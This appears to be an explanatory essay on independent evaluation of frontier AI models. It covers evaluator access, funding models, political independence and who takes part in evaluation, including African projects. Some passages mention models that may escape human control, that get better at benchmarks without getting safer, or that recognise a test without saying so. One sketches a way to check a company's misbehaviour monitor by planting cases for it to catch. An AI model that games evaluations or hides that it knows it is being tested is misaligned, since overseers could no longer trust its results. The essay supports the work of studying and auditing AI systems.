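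The case doesn't show that internal testing is enough. The public hears about a cancelled model only if the company announces it or someone leaks the news, and has no comparable way to learn that a company sold a model that failed internal tests. Outside evaluators would be most useful when a company sells such a model, provided they had seen the results and could publish them.

### Is access the same as evidence?

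In September 2026, shortly after leading companies promised evaluators more access, the Washington research organisation Brookings published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, which warns that access alone is not enough and asks how to ensure that the results are useful. Evaluators also need agreed standards to judge what they find. A building inspector who can enter every room of a house can still offer only an opinion on a beam if nobody has agreed how much weight it must bear.

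Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies rarely make standardised claims that an evaluator could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. When a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training made it safer or just better at benchmarks.

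METR's November assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic supports this argument. METR had extensive access, but it reports that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Readers see even less evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Cotra objects to this kind of arrangement, arguing that nobody can develop safety standards from judgements whose basis is hidden.

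Those who want deeper access reply that evaluators can't produce good evidence without it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test or whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need to see inside models to detect when a model has recognised a test, because the model may not mention this in its written reasoning. Many of these advocates work for organisations that would get more business from such access, but METR's experience supports their argument. Its reviewers would not have learned from the public report alone that Anthropic's monitoring looked weaker than advertised.

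Both sides are right, and a well-designed test would meet both concerns. Suppose a company claims that its monitoring catches at least 90% of serious misbehaviour by its AI agents. An evaluator could secretly plant 50 realistic examples in the company's records and count how many the monitoring catches. If it catches 40, the estimated rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%, so the claim is probably false. The evaluator would need access to run this test, but that access would produce much weaker evidence if the company had claimed only that its monitoring was "robust". Agreeing in advance on the claim and the result that would refute it would be more useful than a longer list of documents to inspect.

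Even then, evaluators would have to take some things on trust. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. They say the top two levels are not yet feasible.

### Who should pay?

Evaluators depend on developers for access and sometimes for income. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers largely control who tests a model, what they test, who pays and what the public sees. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over publication because they were worried about trade secrets. An evaluator that also needs the company's money has another reason to avoid conflict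 with it.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, argue against AI developers paying their evaluators directly. They cite the energy company Enron, which collapsed in the early 2000s. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from Enron in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud. Koivula and Tlaie also warn about evaluators who own shares in AI companies or hope to work for them later.

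| Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | usually the developer | money is available wherever there is a model to test | the evaluator wants to be hired again |
| Philanthropists | the donor chooses whom to support | no need to please a customer | grants can be small, short or tied to the donor's interests |
| Government | officials | stable funding and perhaps legal powers | political pressure |
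| A pooled industry fund | the fund's managers | no direct payment from developer to evaluator | the industry may influence the managers or stop contributing |

Philanthropic funding frees evaluators from relying on developers for money, but Koivula and Tlaie consider it too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. It can also raise suspicions of bias. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members have long given money and attention to catastrophic risks from AI. Critics of these ties may worry that evaluators will find too much danger, which is the opposite of the worry about company funding. Publishing methods and data helps answer both concerns, because readers can judge the work without trusting the funder.

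A government-funded agency does not need developers as customers, but it can lose its independence from politicians. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the US Commerce Department, are reporting informally to a White House office. An administration could use such a channel to influence a test in favour of a company it likes or against one that criticises it. The report does not show that anyone has changed a result.

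Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading developer contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a pooled fund. An independent nonprofit, advised by industry and civil society, would choose and pay the evaluators, and rotate them so that none worked with the same company for too long. At mid-2025 spending levels, the contribution would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. Even $10 million would pay for five laboratory trials like Active Site's, which cost $1.9 million.

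This fund is the most promising of the four for routine testing, because an evaluator could publish a harsh report without losing its next contract. Its weakness is that Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, which the developers run, to set it up and provide the first money. If contributions stay voluntary, companies that dislike the results could stop paying. A legal duty to contribute would prevent this, and a public body could appoint some of the fund's managers.

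But no funding model gives evaluators the right to inspect a company. If a pooled fund hired METR to review a company, the company could still refuse to share anything. Kalkar and colleagues report that some US states have begun to address this. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits of their catastrophic risk assessments from 2028. California will designate qualified evaluators but doesn't require any developer to use one. The Illinois approach is more likely to change what reluctant companies do, though the auditors' independence will still depend on who selects and pays them.

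### Who gets to evaluate at all?

The people who run tests also influence which dangers get tested. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) looked for African AI evaluation projects carried out between November 2022 and December 2025. They assessed 47 of more than 200 candidate sources and found 12 projects that met their criteria, four of them led by institutions outside Africa.

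For each project, Adan and colleagues asked who designed the evaluation and who controlled the computers, data, money and access to models that it needed. African teams often supplied data, knowledge of languages and ideas for tasks, while outside institutions controlled the rest. Teams that designed a test but didn't control the resources never had more than partial independence. According to a United Nations estimate cited in the paper, only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have adequate computing power.

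The same division appears in the joint tests by the international network of government institutes. The institute from Kenya, the only African country among the ten members, annotated data in the first exercises. By the 2025 test of AI agents, Kenyan researchers were writing new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translating material into Kiswahili. But the institutes that led each of the three exercises ran the models, and the published records don't show Kenya doing so in any of them. The EU's AI Office had the opposite role, running tests that others had designed, so money is not the only explanation.

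The sample is small and covers only projects with enough public documentation, so the proportions may not hold for African evaluation as a whole. A missing record also doesn't prove that Kenya could not have run the models. Still, the arrangement has practical drawbacks. A Kenyan researcher might write a task about scams that trick people into returning a mobile-money payment they never received. A designer used to bank cards might not think of this. If a model behaves oddly on that task, the researcher needs to change the wording and try again at once. A team in another country may not notice that anything is wrong, or may not repeat the test when the next model comes out.

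Kalkar and colleagues find that current and proposed US laws on independent evaluation concentrate on frontier companies and catastrophic risks, which leaves other harms with less attention. They want evaluators to also examine how people use AI in particular settings. For example, an employer might use the same model to draft emails and to screen job applicants, but only the screening may need an independent check. The employer rarely has the technical information to do one, and the developer may never see how the employer uses the model. The gap they describe is real, although some of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI and could gain from a wider remit.

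The Belfer Center's figures have the same limit, because its researchers counted a finding as adverse only if it indicated a hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Evidence that a model unfairly rejects older job applicants might therefore not have been counted, so the 86% may be a poor measure of how companies respond to everyday harms.

Skilled evaluators are scarce, so it makes sense to prioritize dangers such as engineered pandemics. But few of the people who could test a hiring tool or a Kiswahili fraud scenario are virologists or hacking experts. Paying employment lawyers and Kenyan fraud investigators to test models would cost more but take few people away from work on catastrophic risks.
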